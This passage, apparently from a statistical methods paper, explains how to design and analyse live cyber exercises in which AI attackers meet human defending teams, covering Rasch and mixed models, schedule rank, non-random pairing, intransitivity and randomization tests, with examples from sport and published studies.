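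That figure describes stability for one kind of effect on one benchmark. A stable estimate can still be wrong, since a prior strong enough to override the data would give the same answer from ten results as from ten thousand. The comparison is still a good reason to avoid the cluster bootstrap in a small exercise. If the analyst resamples four defending teams, any given team is missing from 32% of the samples (0.75⁴). In the invented data, a sample without D4 contains only teams that conceded three matches out of four.

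Hardy and colleagues examined a related weakness by testing how well their statistical model predicts each result when that result is left out. They used an approximation that avoids refitting the model 29,923 times and gives a warning when it may be unreliable. Of the 21 results that triggered warnings, 19 were the only run of a language model on a task, and the other two were the only two runs of GPT-4.1 on one programming task. When the only result for a language model on a task is left out, the statistical model has no direct information about that pairing and can predict the result only from general abilities and difficulties.

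In a schedule where each attacker meets each team once, every pairing is in this position. The estimated spreads and general abilities can still be useful. About 32% of the leaderboard's combinations of task and model, roughly 6,000 in all, had a single run, and very few of these triggered a warning. But a pair's own result can't confirm a prediction about that pair. With only 16 matches, the analyst can skip the approximation and refit the model 16 times, leaving out one match each time. If leaving out a single match changes the order of the attackers, the report on the exercise should say so.

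### Can a model predict well with poor estimates?

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted a Rasch model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Agents averaged only 1.2 attempts at each task they tried. The number of attempts per pair is therefore similar to that in a live exercise, but each agent and task had many more results in total.

The measure of fit was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The fitted model scored 0.937 on the data used to fit it. The AUC was still 0.715 when every task had the same difficulty, 0.806 when each task had the average difficulty of its benchmark, and 0.610 when the difficulties were shuffled at random. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones,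 so a model can predict many results correctly without information about individual tasks.

The same could happen with defending teams. If attackers vary widely, even a model that treats all teams as identical may have a high AUC, so a high AUC does not show that estimated team strengths are accurate. A better test is to fit the model with and without the team effect and compare the predictions for matches left out of the fit. Only an improvement from adding the effect is evidence that the team estimates contain useful information.

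Krsteski and Meyer also tried to predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, using features such as the task's wording. The rank correlation between their predictions and the difficulty estimated from actual attempts was 0.40 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for tasks from an unfamiliar one. Ge and colleagues had reported encouraging results for coding tasks, but they evaluated their predictions by AUC rather than rank correlation. Organisers will still need trial runs to find out how hard a new network is.

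### What does tennis add?

In tennis, the server and the returner have different jobs, as attackers and defenders do. *Bayesian isotonic logistic regression via constrained splines* (2019) analyses points from Grand Slam singles matches from 2012 onwards. It gives each player a rally ability and a serve advantage that changes with the length of the rally. When a point ends on the serve, the server wins it 83% of the time among men (95% interval 75% to 94%), or 1.6 logits, and 69% of the time among women, or 0.8 logits. These figures leave out points that turn into rallies, so they are not the server's overall chance of winning a point. The serve advantage declines as the rally goes on.

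The serve advantage resembles the baseline m, the attackers' advantage when both sides are average. That advantage may also change during a match, for example if the defenders are slow to notice an intrusion but respond effectively once they do. A single baseline would average over both phases, whereas the hurdle model gives each stage its own difficulty.

Tennis players take turns serving, so the data can separate the advantage of serving from each player's ability. In the exercises considered here, the AI systems always attack and the human teams always defend. The baseline therefore combines how much the rules and networks favour attackers with how good these AI systems are compared with these teams. The baseline of 0.59 in the invented data could come from either, and more matches of the same kind would not separate them. Adding human attackers against the same teams would at least show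 whether the AI systems attack better than people do.

Sport also provides evidence that pooling improves prediction, though for one side at a time. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) models where college players' serves land, with separate values for each combination of player, period and target region. Partial pooling predicted held-out serves substantially better than separate estimates did, as the researchers expected with so few serves per combination. The returner does not affect where a serve lands, and the baseball averages studied by Efron and Morris likewise had no separate term for the pitcher. Baio and Blangiardo's football model is closer to a live exercise because it estimates attack and defence together.

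The organisers of a live exercise can test the predictive gain on their own results. They can fit the model to all rounds but the last, predict the last round, and compare its errors with those of predictions based on each attacker's raw win rate. Four matches are too few for a useful comparison, but repeating the test over several exercises would show whether estimating both attacker and defender effects predicts better than using win rates.

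## Can existing exercises with human defenders be analysed this way?

Existing exercises allow only part of this analysis. Controlled experiments record which attackers faced which defenders, but each uses a single network and one or two attackers. Large live events have many teams, but their organisers don't publish the pairings.

Three experiments put people against automated attackers. Nyberg and colleagues used a simulated company network called ADS-24. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), people defended a manufacturer's network in a browser game. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) studied a cloud defence game. The table compares them with a US college competition that Anthropic entered and with the contests in *Cybersecurity AI*, where AI agents played both sides.

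| Exercise | Attackers | Defenders | Networks | Who met whom | What the schedule can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-24 | 2 | 5 people | 1 | Each person met one attacker once | No effect from luck |
| Browser game | 2 | 120 people | 1 | Each person met one attacker seven times | Attackers on average, and people who met the same attacker |
| Cloud game | 1, which learns | 80 people | 1 | One session of 40 rounds each | People, while the attacker is still the same for all |
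| College regional | 1 human red team | 8 human teams and Claude | 1, altered for Claude | The red team attacked everyone | Teams, if attacked equally hard |
| AI against AI | 1 model | The same model | 20 | 23 matches | Networks, imprecisely |

ADS-24 and the browser game each have a rank one lower than required. The other three pass the rank check only because each has a single attacker, so there are no differences between attackers to determine.

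### Five people on ADS-24

Each of the five people played one match against the automated attack tool, Lore. Persons A, B and C faced it in a setting called Guided, where it ignored machines off the fastest route to a payroll server. D and E faced it in a setting called Exploratory, where it picked machines more randomly and had more kinds of attack available. Because nobody faced both settings, we could rate Exploratory as a stronger attacker and D and E as stronger defenders by the same amount without changing the model's predictions for any of the five matches.

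The average costs of intrusion and lost service show why this matters. All these runs included simulated employees.

| Defender | Guided | Exploratory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 | 7,992 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 | 2,632 |
| Vejde | 13,205 | 14,270 | 1,065 |
| Vejde trained with noise | 5,812 | 8,597 | 2,785 |
| People | 2,956 (A, B, C) | 2,875 (D, E) | −81 |

On an undefended network, Exploratory did almost four times as much damage as Guided, yet the two groups of people had nearly equal losses. The five results could mean either that D and E are much better defenders than A, B and C, or that people in general are good at containing Exploratory.

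The automated defenders met both attackers, so they could link the two groups of people if the effects were additive, but the effects clearly aren't. Estimating the difference between the attackers from Vejde's results gives D and E a predicted average cost of 1,810 against Guided, which is better than any of the three people who faced it. Estimating it from the undefended runs gives −5,117, which is impossible. Ratios avoid negative costs, but the prediction still ranges from about 760 to 2,660. Vejde shut down so many machines that its costs were high against either attacker, so its results are of little use for measuring how the attackers differ.

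With one match per person, we also can't tell skill from luck. The costs of A, B and C had a standard deviation of 564. The three active automated defenders follow fixed policies, yet each one's costs against Guided varied from run to run, with standard deviations between 694 and 1,569. Three equally good people could easily have produced differences as large as those between A, B and C.

### Seven episodes per player

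Prebot and colleagues recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each defended the same seven machines in seven episodes of 25 moves. One attacker, Beeline, had the route to the main server in advance and followed it directly. The other, Meander, tried to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving on.

Each player met only one of the two attackers in the main task, so the graph of players and attackers has two disconnected parts, as on ADS-24. Every player had already played a ten-move practice episode against each attacker, but the attackers behave almost identically for the first ten moves, so the practice results don't usefully link the two parts.

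Players were assigned to attackers at random, so the two groups should be about equally strong on average and their losses can still be compared. Players lost 56 points per episode to Beeline and 35 to Meander. The 21-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 36, so Beeline probably does more damage against players like these.

Whether Beeline is also harder to defend against depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the maximum possible loss. A player who did nothing would lose up to 160 points to Beeline and 100 to Meander. Players lost more points to Beeline, but they lost 35% of the maximum in both cases.

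The seven episodes also help to separate lasting differences between players from luck. The data are public, and an analyst could score each episode as 1 if the attacker disrupted the main server at least once, then fit:

```
disrupted ~ adversary * episode + (1 | participant)
```

The `*` lets the effect of practice differ between the attackers. This is necessary because losses and disruptions fell with practice against Beeline but showed no clear change against Meander.

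The model would also estimate the spread in strength among human defenders, which AI leaderboards can't provide. The published analysis used 119 players. If we knew all their strengths exactly, the 95% interval for the spread would be 0.89 to 1.15 times the sample value, far narrower than for four teams. But this spread would include any advantage a player had against one particular attacker, because no player faced both attackers.

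It would also be a doubtful prior for professional teams, because only 12 of the 120 players had both a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operations and security. Players with more security background lost slightly more points. Prebot and colleagues suggest that these players spent too many moves analysing alerts.

### An attacker that learns

Beeline and Meander follow fixed rules, whereas the attacker in the cloud game learned during play. Aref and colleagues had 80 software and IT workers play 40 rounds each on a graph of six cloud weaknesses. In every round, the player chose one weakness to defend and the attacker chose one to attack, and the attack succeeded if the choices differed. The attacker made about 66% of its moves at random in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten, and based the rest on what it had learned.

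If each session started with a fresh copy, as this schedule suggests, the 80 sessions ended with 80 different attackers, each trained against one player. By the last rounds, attackers are therefore nested within players, and a weak defender can't be distinguished from one who happened to train a strong attacker. Players also gain experience over the 40 rounds, so a change in the score can come from either the attacker or the player. Saving a copy of the attacker after one session and having many other defenders play against it would solve the problem.

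The researchers fitted a mixed model with a random effect for each player and fixed effects for the stage of the session and the version of the game, but no terms for attackers or networks. One version showed forecasts based on the attacker's likely moves. Players who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, against 85.3% for the others, a difference of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.9). Unlike the players in the browser game, these players chose which version to join, so even a clear difference might have reflected differences between the people who chose each version.

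The 40 rounds also can't be treated as 40 independent matches, because each choice depended on the previous result. Across the versions, players defended the same weakness again after 27% to 36% of their successes but only 8% to 13% of their failures.

### Large live events

Standoff is a series of cyber exercises run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) reported that in October 2026 human teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and AI agents. The teams reconstructed each attack from the entry point to the goal and tried to work out whether a person or an AI agent was behind it. Their scores depended on the accuracy of their investigation and the possible harm to the business.

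In such a match, teams succeed by explaining an attack correctly rather than by stopping it. If every team investigated the same attacks, an analyst could fit a Rasch model directly, treating the teams as pupils and the attacks as exam questions. However, Antipov's account names the winners but does not give the number of teams or list which attacks each team investigated. An automated system, MaxPatrol O2, worked on the incidents alongside the human teams, but the organisers published no comparable score for it.

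The label "AI agent" is also too broad to identify an attacker. In a September trial that Standoff's online platform helped run, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full practice attack.

Standoff 17, a four-day event in June 2026, was larger. Twenty-three attacking teams caused 245 critical events, and the defenders identified 551 incidents. The event page (Standoff 365, 2026) lists results for attackers and defenders separately. This is like publishing the row and column totals of the invented data set without the results of its 16 matches. Under the Rasch model, totals for each attacker, defending team and network would be enough to estimate the effects if the schedule were also public, but not to check whether the model fits. However, the totals would all have to count the same outcome, and critical events and identified incidents are different outcomes.

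Success rates alone may not separate the best teams. Standoff 365 (2025) ranked defenders within each industry at a 2025 event, and the top three oil and gas teams each investigated all seven attacks. However, their average investigation times were 6 hours 45 minutes, 13 hours 56 minutes and 20 hours 10 minutes. A useful release would therefore include the investigation time for each attack.

Positive Technologies has also announced training in which security teams face a group of AI agents that choose their own route through the network (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников*). If many teams face the same version of these agents on several networks, the records could supply the data that the other exercises lack.

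In college competitions, the organisers' red team attacks all the defending teams, so the results can be used to rank defenders but not to compare attackers. Ranking AI attackers needs the opposite design. Claude defended in two of these events, but its results can't reliably link them because it was a different defender in each. Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands in the qualifier, and they improved its tools before the regional final.

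A log of which red team member attacked which team, and when, might let analysts treat the red team as several attackers instead of one. If the members rotated between teams, part of the crossed design would already exist. Inside Telecom's *Cyber Experts Tap Autonomous Offensive Bots to Run Multi-Vector Network Warfare* reports that both sides used AI agents at a college event in May 2026. The log of such an event would need to list each side's AI tools, because a team with different tools is a different unit.

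### AI on both sides

Contests between AI agents avoid most of these practical problems. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Each team defended one copy of a machine while attacking the other team's copy, so the matches gave 46 attacks. Of these, 13 gained access, a success rate of 28% (−0.93 logits).

The same model played every role in these matches, so they can't show which AI system attacks or defends better. They can show how the 20 machines differ, but only roughly, because most were attacked only twice. Adding other models on both sides would fix the first problem at little cost, and repeating matches would fix the second. Neither change would show how much human teams differ or how they learn.

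The researchers wanted to know whether the agents were better at gaining access or at patching weaknesses. They acknowledged that mixed models suit paired results like theirs, but used Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as independent. They argued that assuming independence makes a difference harder to detect. That is true if access and patching tend to succeed on the same machines. But if a patch by one team stops the other team's attack, the two outcomes are negatively related, and the test can detect a difference too easily.

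### The smallest change that would work

On ADS-24, one extra match, between C and Exploratory, would connect the two groups of people and raise the rank from 5 to the required 6. But the comparison between the groups would depend entirely on C's two matches, and the study would still have only one network.

The browser game is a better starting point. It needs a second network, N2, but no more episodes per player. The researchers would assign players at random to four groups, and every player would change both attacker and network halfway through:

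| Group | Episodes 1–3 | Episodes 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beeline on N1 | Meander on N2 |
| 2 | Meander on N2 | Beeline on N1 |
| 3 | Beeline on N2 | Meander on N1 |
| 4 | Meander on N1 | Beeline on N2 |

Let A be Meander's ability minus Beeline's, S the difficulty of N2 minus that of N1, and L the strength that players gain through practice. Each player's own strength cancels when we compare the two halves of a session. The attacker's logit then changes by:

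- A − S − L in group 1
- −A + S − L in group 2
- A + S − L in group 3
- −A − S − L in group 4

Half the difference between groups 1 and 2 is A − S, and half the difference between groups 3 and 4 is A + S. The average of these two numbers is A, and half the gap between them is S, so the comparison of attackers no longer depends on the two groups of players being equally strong.

If one attacker has a particular advantage on one network, the average results of groups 1 and 2 will differ from those of groups 3 and 4. Random assignment makes that difference meaningful. The design is weaker if experience carries over unevenly, for example if learning Beeline's route helps a player against Meander more than the reverse.

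Two attackers and two networks are enough to compare those particular attackers and networks, which should therefore be fixed effects, but they provide almost no information about how much attackers or networks vary in general. Replacing Beeline and Meander with two AI models would make the game a small set of live matches between AI and people, and each further model or network would help to estimate that variation.

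Standoff may not need to change its schedule. If its attackers already meet several teams on several networks, publishing the individual results could be enough for this analysis.

### What the data release should contain

The release should have one row per match, including matches that were cancelled or went wrong, with these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Match | Identifier, date, place in the order of play, time limit |
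| Attacker | Model version, software, tools, budget, any memory of earlier matches |
| Defender | Code for the team, members present, experience, AI tools, earlier matches against this attacker or on this network |
| Network | Identifier, version, starting state, known faults |
| Pairing | How the organisers chose it, and the reason for any cancellation |
| Result | Whether the attacker reached its goal, furthest stage, times of each stage and of detection, time when recording stopped |
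| Defensive actions | What the team did, when, and whether it took effect |

The smaller studies already do some of this. *Cybersecurity AI* has a table with one row per match, giving the machine and both teams' results, and the researchers also recorded running time, tokens and cost. Nyberg and colleagues released the alerts and the attack tool's log of which actions succeeded and failed. An analyst can use that log to reconstruct the stages of an attack without relying on what the defenders noticed.

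The last field matters because, in their experience, commands to shut down or isolate a machine sometimes failed, for example because a queue was full. Without a record of such failures, the analyst would blame the defender for a fault in the range.

The release should also include test runs without defenders. For several rounds on ADS-24, a fault stopped Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers credited the automated defenders with blocking its attacks. They discovered the fault only when they compared those defenders with one that did nothing. They then began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacker still worked.

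## What happens when the model's assumptions fail?

The match equation assumes that effects add together and stay the same throughout an exercise. It also assumes that the units are typical draws from their populations and that nobody matched attackers to teams by strength. Live matches can violate all of these assumptions, and sixteen results will rarely be enough to detect the violations.

### When strength depends on the opponent

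Security teams differ in what they watch. One may rely on endpoint alerts, which come from software on each machine. Another may hunt for odd patterns in network traffic, and a third may check who logs in from where. Suppose each of three attackers has a method that exactly one of these teams catches every time:

| | Endpoint team | Traffic team | Login team | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
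| Scanning attacker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Password attacker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The malware attacker beats the traffic team, which stops the scanning attacker. The scanning attacker beats the login team, which stops the password attacker. The password attacker beats the endpoint team, which stops the malware attacker.

The additive model predicts a 67% chance of success in every match, even though the table fully determines each outcome. All three attackers have the same total, and so do all three teams, so the model estimates every ability and every strength as 0. More matches would make the 67% estimate more precise without correcting the error. The ranking also depends on who took part. Without the login team, the password attacker would have a perfect record and rank first.

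One meeting of each pair isn't enough to detect the cycle. Given these totals, the three failures could fall in six arrangements, each of which would be a cycle of the same kind, and the additive model makes all six equally likely. One rematch of every pair would be enough, because all nine results would repeat. That would happen only 0.5% of the time if every match had a 67% chance of success.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, studied the same problem in the Elo score, which gives each chess player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. They showed that the score can fail even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is favoured against both opponents, but player 2 gets the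 higher score because player 2's winning probabilities add up to more. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) adds that cycles are easy to overlook. In its simulations, cycles could appear in the winning probabilities even when players mixed only Rock and Scissors.

Differences between networks can break additivity too. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes cyber range experiments in which AI defenders opened new weaknesses while trying to close old ones. Some of their scripts left passwords in readable files, and some of their firewall rules allowed traffic on the ports that the attacker used. On segmented networks, attackers could reach dead ends where no amount of skill helped. A failure there gives no information about ability, but partial pooling underestimates the network's difficulty and so attributes part of the failure to the attacker. This distorts the ranking if only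 some attackers played that network.

An attacker's success can also peak at a moderate level of a trait, since an attacker may set off alerts by being too bold or run out of time by being too cautious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models such tendencies with a success curve that rises to an ideal band and then falls. In its tests on language models, combining these tendencies with capabilities predicted results better than using either alone. The ideal amount of caution probably depends on how watchful the defending team is, which again breaks additivity.

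Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers and multiply them across opponents, which improved predictions on real games. With four attackers and four teams, a comparable product term would use five of the six spare degrees of freedom in the rotation. A small exercise is better off testing one interaction that the organisers suspect and name in advance, such as one between malware-based attackers and teams that rely on endpoint alerts, because this uses only one degree of freedom.

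### When the order of play looks like ability

Defenders learn, tire and share notes, so a team's strength can change between matches. Suppose four identical attackers meet every team in the order A1, A2, A3, A4. The attacker's logit of winning is 2 in a team's first match and falls by 1 in each later match as the team learns. The attackers' chances of winning are then 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%, and their expected wins in four matches are 3.5, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.1. These are close to the totals of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the invented data, so learning alone could produce that ranking.

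A term for the order of play can't fix this schedule, because each attacker always plays in the same position, so the order has to vary. If organisers draw a separate random order for each of the four teams, no attacker has a systematic advantage, but the difference between two attackers' average positions still has a standard deviation of about 0.9 places. Learning of 0.3 logits per match then adds a typical error of about 0.27 logits to their comparison. The four-round schedule given earlier avoids this error because every attacker plays once in every round, and a term for the round then estimates the learning.

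A term for the round can't show why teams improve. If every team plays in every round, each team gains experience and accumulates notes from other teams at the same time. Keeping teams apart until the exercise ends is simpler than separating the two effects afterwards. The term also assumes that teams learn at the same rate against every attacker. *Security under Uncertainty* found that human defenders made better choices, and switched less, against attackers that played at random than against attackers that adapted to them. The defenders seemed to learn gradually that the random attackers' strategy never changed. A predictable attacker will therefore look weaker the later a team meets it, while an adaptive one may look just as strong.

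The timing of an evaluation can change its result, as the cloud defence game shows. Aref and colleagues compared two groups of people with two automated defenders. Both groups of people protected more data than both automated defenders in the first ten rounds, less in the next ten, and more again after that. The differences were small compared with the variation within each group, but an evaluation of rounds 1 to 10 would have ranked people and automated defenders in the opposite order to an evaluation of rounds 11 to 20.

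The attacker can also change. If a developer updates an AI model halfway through an exercise, the estimate averages the two versions and doesn't accurately describe either one. The organisers should fix the version in advance or, if they can't, treat the two versions as separate attackers, each with half the matches.

### When the units are not a random sample

Random-effects models assume that teams are interchangeable draws from a population. Teams that volunteer for an exercise are probably stronger than average and more alike. The estimated baseline for attacker success is then too low for ordinary teams, which makes AI attackers look less dangerous than they are, and the estimated spread between teams is too small. Comparisons between attackers are less affected, because an equal shift in every team's strength cancels out under the additive model.

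AI models from the same developer may share training data and methods, so they are not independent. If three attackers come from one developer and their abilities have a correlation of 0.5, they give as much information about the average attacker as 1.5 independent ones would. Near-copies also distort the defenders' ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that the errors in Elo's predictions can grow quickly as similar agents join. Suppose two near-copies of the malware attacker join the cycle above. The endpoint team now stops three of the five attackers and the other teams stop one each. The model therefore rates the endpoint team 1.8 logits stronger than each of the others, even though its detection is no better, because most of the attackers use the method it catches.

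The usual remedy is to add a random effect for developer, `(1 | developer)`. Leaving out a grouping like this moves its variance into the remaining effects. *Consequences of Misspecifying Levels of Variance in Cross-Classified Longitudinal Data Structures* describes an analysis of pupils who had attended both a middle school and a high school. Ignoring the middle schools nearly doubled the estimated variance between high schools, from 8.37 to 15.98. With four attackers, though, the data can hardly separate developer effects from model effects, so the analyst needs to either set a prior on the developer effect or include only one model per developer.

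Assuming a normal distribution is less of a worry, though it tends to pull exceptional attackers too far towards the average. In simulations by Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, wrongly assuming normality caused only modest bias, while leaving out slopes that varied between groups did more harm because it made standard errors too small. In an exercise, this would happen if newer AI models had a large advantage against some teams and none against others, but the statistical model used the same advantage for every team.

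### When strong teams get strong attackers

Organisers may match the best attackers against the best defending teams to keep contests even. A model with random team effects then underestimates those attackers. A similar problem has been well measured in US college sport, where strong teams arrange more home games than weak ones, often against weaker visitors. Part of the apparent home advantage is therefore due to the strength of the home teams.

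Karl (2018), in *Avoiding Bias Due to Nonrandom Scheduling When Modeling Trends in Home-Field Advantage*, simulated seasons on the real schedules with a true home advantage of 3 points. Fixed team effects recovered 3.00 in every sport. Random team effects gave these averages:

| College sport | Estimated advantage | 95% intervals that contained 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 3.37 | 89% |
| Men's basketball | 3.26 | 62% |
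| Women's basketball | 3.13 | 87% |

When Karl shuffled the teams over the same schedules, the bias disappeared. It was also negligible in the professional leagues, where teams play about equally often at home and away. If the numbers of home and away games are exactly equal, the two methods give the same estimate, even if the schedule depends on the teams' strength.

The bias comes from partial pooling. Suppose equally good attackers X and Y each play half of all the matches. Strong teams (strength +1) play three matches against X and one against Y, and weak teams (strength −1) do the reverse. On average X faces opposition one logit stronger, so a comparison that ignores the teams puts X one logit too low. To see how much of this a random-effects model corrects, treat each match as a score with the noise of an even match:

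1. Comparing X and Y within each team is fair, because the team's strength cancels.
2. Comparing teams that mostly met X with teams that mostly met Y is unfair. It puts X four logits too low, because a strength gap of two logits goes with a difference of only half a match in X's share of each match.
3. The model weights both comparisons by their precision. With a team spread of 1 logit, the unfair one gets a weight of 1/7.

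The model's estimate for X is therefore 4/7 of a logit (0.57) too low, so the model removes less than half of the error. With 16 matches per team in the same proportions, the weight falls to 1/16 and the error falls to 0.25 logits.

In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak proposed a simple remedy, which is to add each group's average of the predictor to the model. Here the average is the share of a team's matches that it played against X:

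```
success ~ 0 + attacker + share_X + (1 | defender)
```

The new term lets teams that met X more often be stronger or weaker than the others. It accounts for these differences between teams, so the estimated difference between X and Y comes from comparing matches within the same team. In a linear model, adding group averages gives the same estimate as fixed effects, a known result restated in *Fixed Effects and the Generalized Mundlak Estimator* (2018).

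The equivalence is only approximate for wins and losses. In *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting*, Bai, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) found that neither method removes the bias completely, but the mixed model with group averages tended to be less biased than fixed effects. They recommend using it with standard errors from a cluster bootstrap, but the bootstrap works best with many groups, so it doesn't suit four teams.

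The remedy also needs more teams than attackers. Four attackers require three share terms, and four teams have only three independent differences between them, so the random effect would have nothing left to describe. In a small exercise, the analyst can instead use a single average, such as the share of newer AI models among the attackers each team met. For large leaderboards, *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) develops a pooling method that allows the two kinds of effect to be correlated from the start. The invented rotation needs no correction because every team met every attacker once, which makes all the shares equal.

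### Checks that work with sixteen matches

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the results are too improbable under the model, but it has almost no power here, so a good fit is no evidence that the effects are additive. Suppose each pairing, independently of the others, is equally likely to give the attacker a 90% or a 10% chance of winning. If each pair meets once, the results are indistinguishable from coin tosses, so a test that wrongly rejects coin tosses 5% of the time will detect these huge pairing effects only 5% of the time. In the invented data, leaving the networks aside, only three arrangements of the ten wins fit the attackers' and teams' totals, so an exact test for pairing effects could never give a p-value below one third.

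Simulating the planned exercise is more useful, and organisers can do it before anyone plays:

1. Choose plausible abilities, strengths and difficulties, and generate results for the planned schedule.
2. Fit the model and compare its estimates with the chosen values.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, then again with a fault added, such as learning of 0.5 logits per round or one strong pairing effect.

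The first two steps show what the schedule can achieve at best. For example, if one attacker is a logit better than another and each plays four roughly even matches, the better one wins more matches 65% of the time, ties 21% of the time and wins fewer 14% of the time. The third step shows which faults would change the conclusions.

After the exercise, the analyst should leave out one defender at a time and recompute the attackers' totals. In the invented data, this never reverses the order of the totals, but it often produces ties. Without D4, A1 and A2 tie. Without D2, A2 and A3 tie. A4's only win was against D2, so a report should not describe A4 as able to beat teams in general.

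A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to simulate new tables of results and compares them with the real one. Baio and Blangiardo found the fault in their football model this way, when the simulated seasons gave Juventus too few points. In a small exercise, the attackers' totals are a weak test because the model was fitted to them, though they can reveal a gross mistake such as a prior that is much too narrow. Totals by round are more informative if the model has no term for the round. Suppose seven of the ten successes came in the first eight matches. If every match had the same chance of success, at least seven would fall in the first half about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence of learning, but a good reason to add a term for the round.

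*A Diagnostic for Bias in Linear Mixed Model Estimators* (Karl and Zimmerman, 2020) describes a check for non-random assignment. The check shuffles the estimated team effects over the schedule many times and tests whether the actual arrangement biases the estimate more than most shuffles do. Four teams have only 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 4%. For an exercise of this size, asking the organisers how they chose the pairings is more reliable.

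### Is ability the right thing to measure?

An organiser may care less about an ability estimate in logits than about how often an attacker would succeed against certain teams on certain networks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that these are different quantities. A success rate measures average performance on a stated set of tasks, whereas ability is a parameter that has meaning only within a particular statistical model. They tested seven language models on eight tasks, and the two measures mostly gave the same ranking. But one model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a higher ability score on the one with harder questions. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to say which measure they mean and to check whether their conclusions hold under the other.

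An attacker's chance of success against an average team can differ a lot from its average success rate across all teams. When the baseline is 0, an attacker of ability 1 has a 73% chance against an average team. If half of the teams have strength +3 and half have −3, its average success rate is only 55%.

The fitted model gives both quantities, because the analyst can predict the result for every team and network on a stated list and average the predictions. For A1, the average over all 16 combinations of team and network is about 80%, close to its 81% against average opposition. If the effects are additive, attackers also rank in the same order on every such list, because a more able attacker has a better chance in every match. Hardy and colleagues found that adjusted abilities agreed with outside benchmarks better than raw averages did, which is modest support for using ability when the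 conditions vary.

The objection is much stronger when the effects aren't additive. In the cycle, all three attackers have the same ability. But if 60% of real teams rely on endpoint alerts and 20% use each of the other methods, the malware attacker succeeds 40% of the time and the other two succeed 80% of the time. If the organisers suspect such interactions, they should report success rates for each kind of team and treat any overall ranking as specific to the mix of teams they tested.

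Jo and Wilson also point out that AI systems make systematic errors where the usual statistical models assume random ones. For instance, a language model's performance can depend on the exact wording of its instructions. If every match uses the same wording, its effect becomes part of the attacker's estimated ability, and running more matches will not separate the two. Organisers can vary the wording between matches, or state that the instructions are part of the attacker.

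### A test without the model

A randomization test needs none of these assumptions about how results arise, because it relies on the organisers' lottery. The organisers first set 16 slots by deciding which team will defend which network and when. They then draw at random one of the 576 ways to assign four attackers so that each meets every team once and plays every network once. If the attackers are interchangeable, any of them would have had the same result in a given slot. The analyst can therefore keep the 16 results in place, recalculate the attackers' totals under all 576 assignments, and count how many give a difference at least as large as the real one.

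Suppose the invented data came from such a lottery, and the organisers had predicted that A1 would do better than A4. A1 won three more matches than A4. Of the 576 possible assignments, 32 give a lead at least that large, so the p-value is 5.6%. The model, with all spreads set to 1 logit, gave a 94% probability that A1 is stronger. The two figures measure different things, but both indicate fairly good evidence that A1 is stronger.

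The result changes if nobody named A1 and A4 in advance. Of the 576 assignments, 384 (67%) produce the observed totals of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the rest produce 3, 3, 2 and 2. The test therefore gives no evidence that the attackers differ, even though the observed totals look like a clear ranking.

The test remains valid if teams learn, tire or share notes, and if the effects don't add up. It doesn't require a prior or assume a normal distribution, and readers can check it by counting. But it doesn't estimate how much better A1 is, how strong D4 is or what would happen in an unplayed pairing. Like the model, it fails to detect the cycle, because the attackers' totals there are equal.

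If the organisers name a single comparison in advance, the randomization test should be the main evidence, reported with the model's estimate of the size of the difference. The model is better when the schedule has gaps or the aim is to rate attackers, teams and networks together. To keep both options open, organisers need to assign the pairings by lot before the first match, because the test is not guaranteed to be valid if they choose the pairings by hand.

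## What can be claimed about defenders and networks that were not tested?

A fitted model supports several different claims about an attacker. Here are four of them for A1 in the invented data, with all three spreads at 1 logit:

| Claim | Estimate for A1 |
|---|---|
| Success rate over the four teams and four networks in the exercise | 80% |
| Chance of success against an average team on an average network | 81% |
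| Success rate across new teams on new networks | 75% |
| Probability that A1 is stronger than A2 | 70% |

The 80% figure includes 12 combinations of team and network that A1 never faced. It is suitable for a company that only cares about its own four teams and networks. A government that wants to know how dangerous the attacker would be against other teams and networks needs the 75% figure.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the same distinction for question benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. According to NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark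 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

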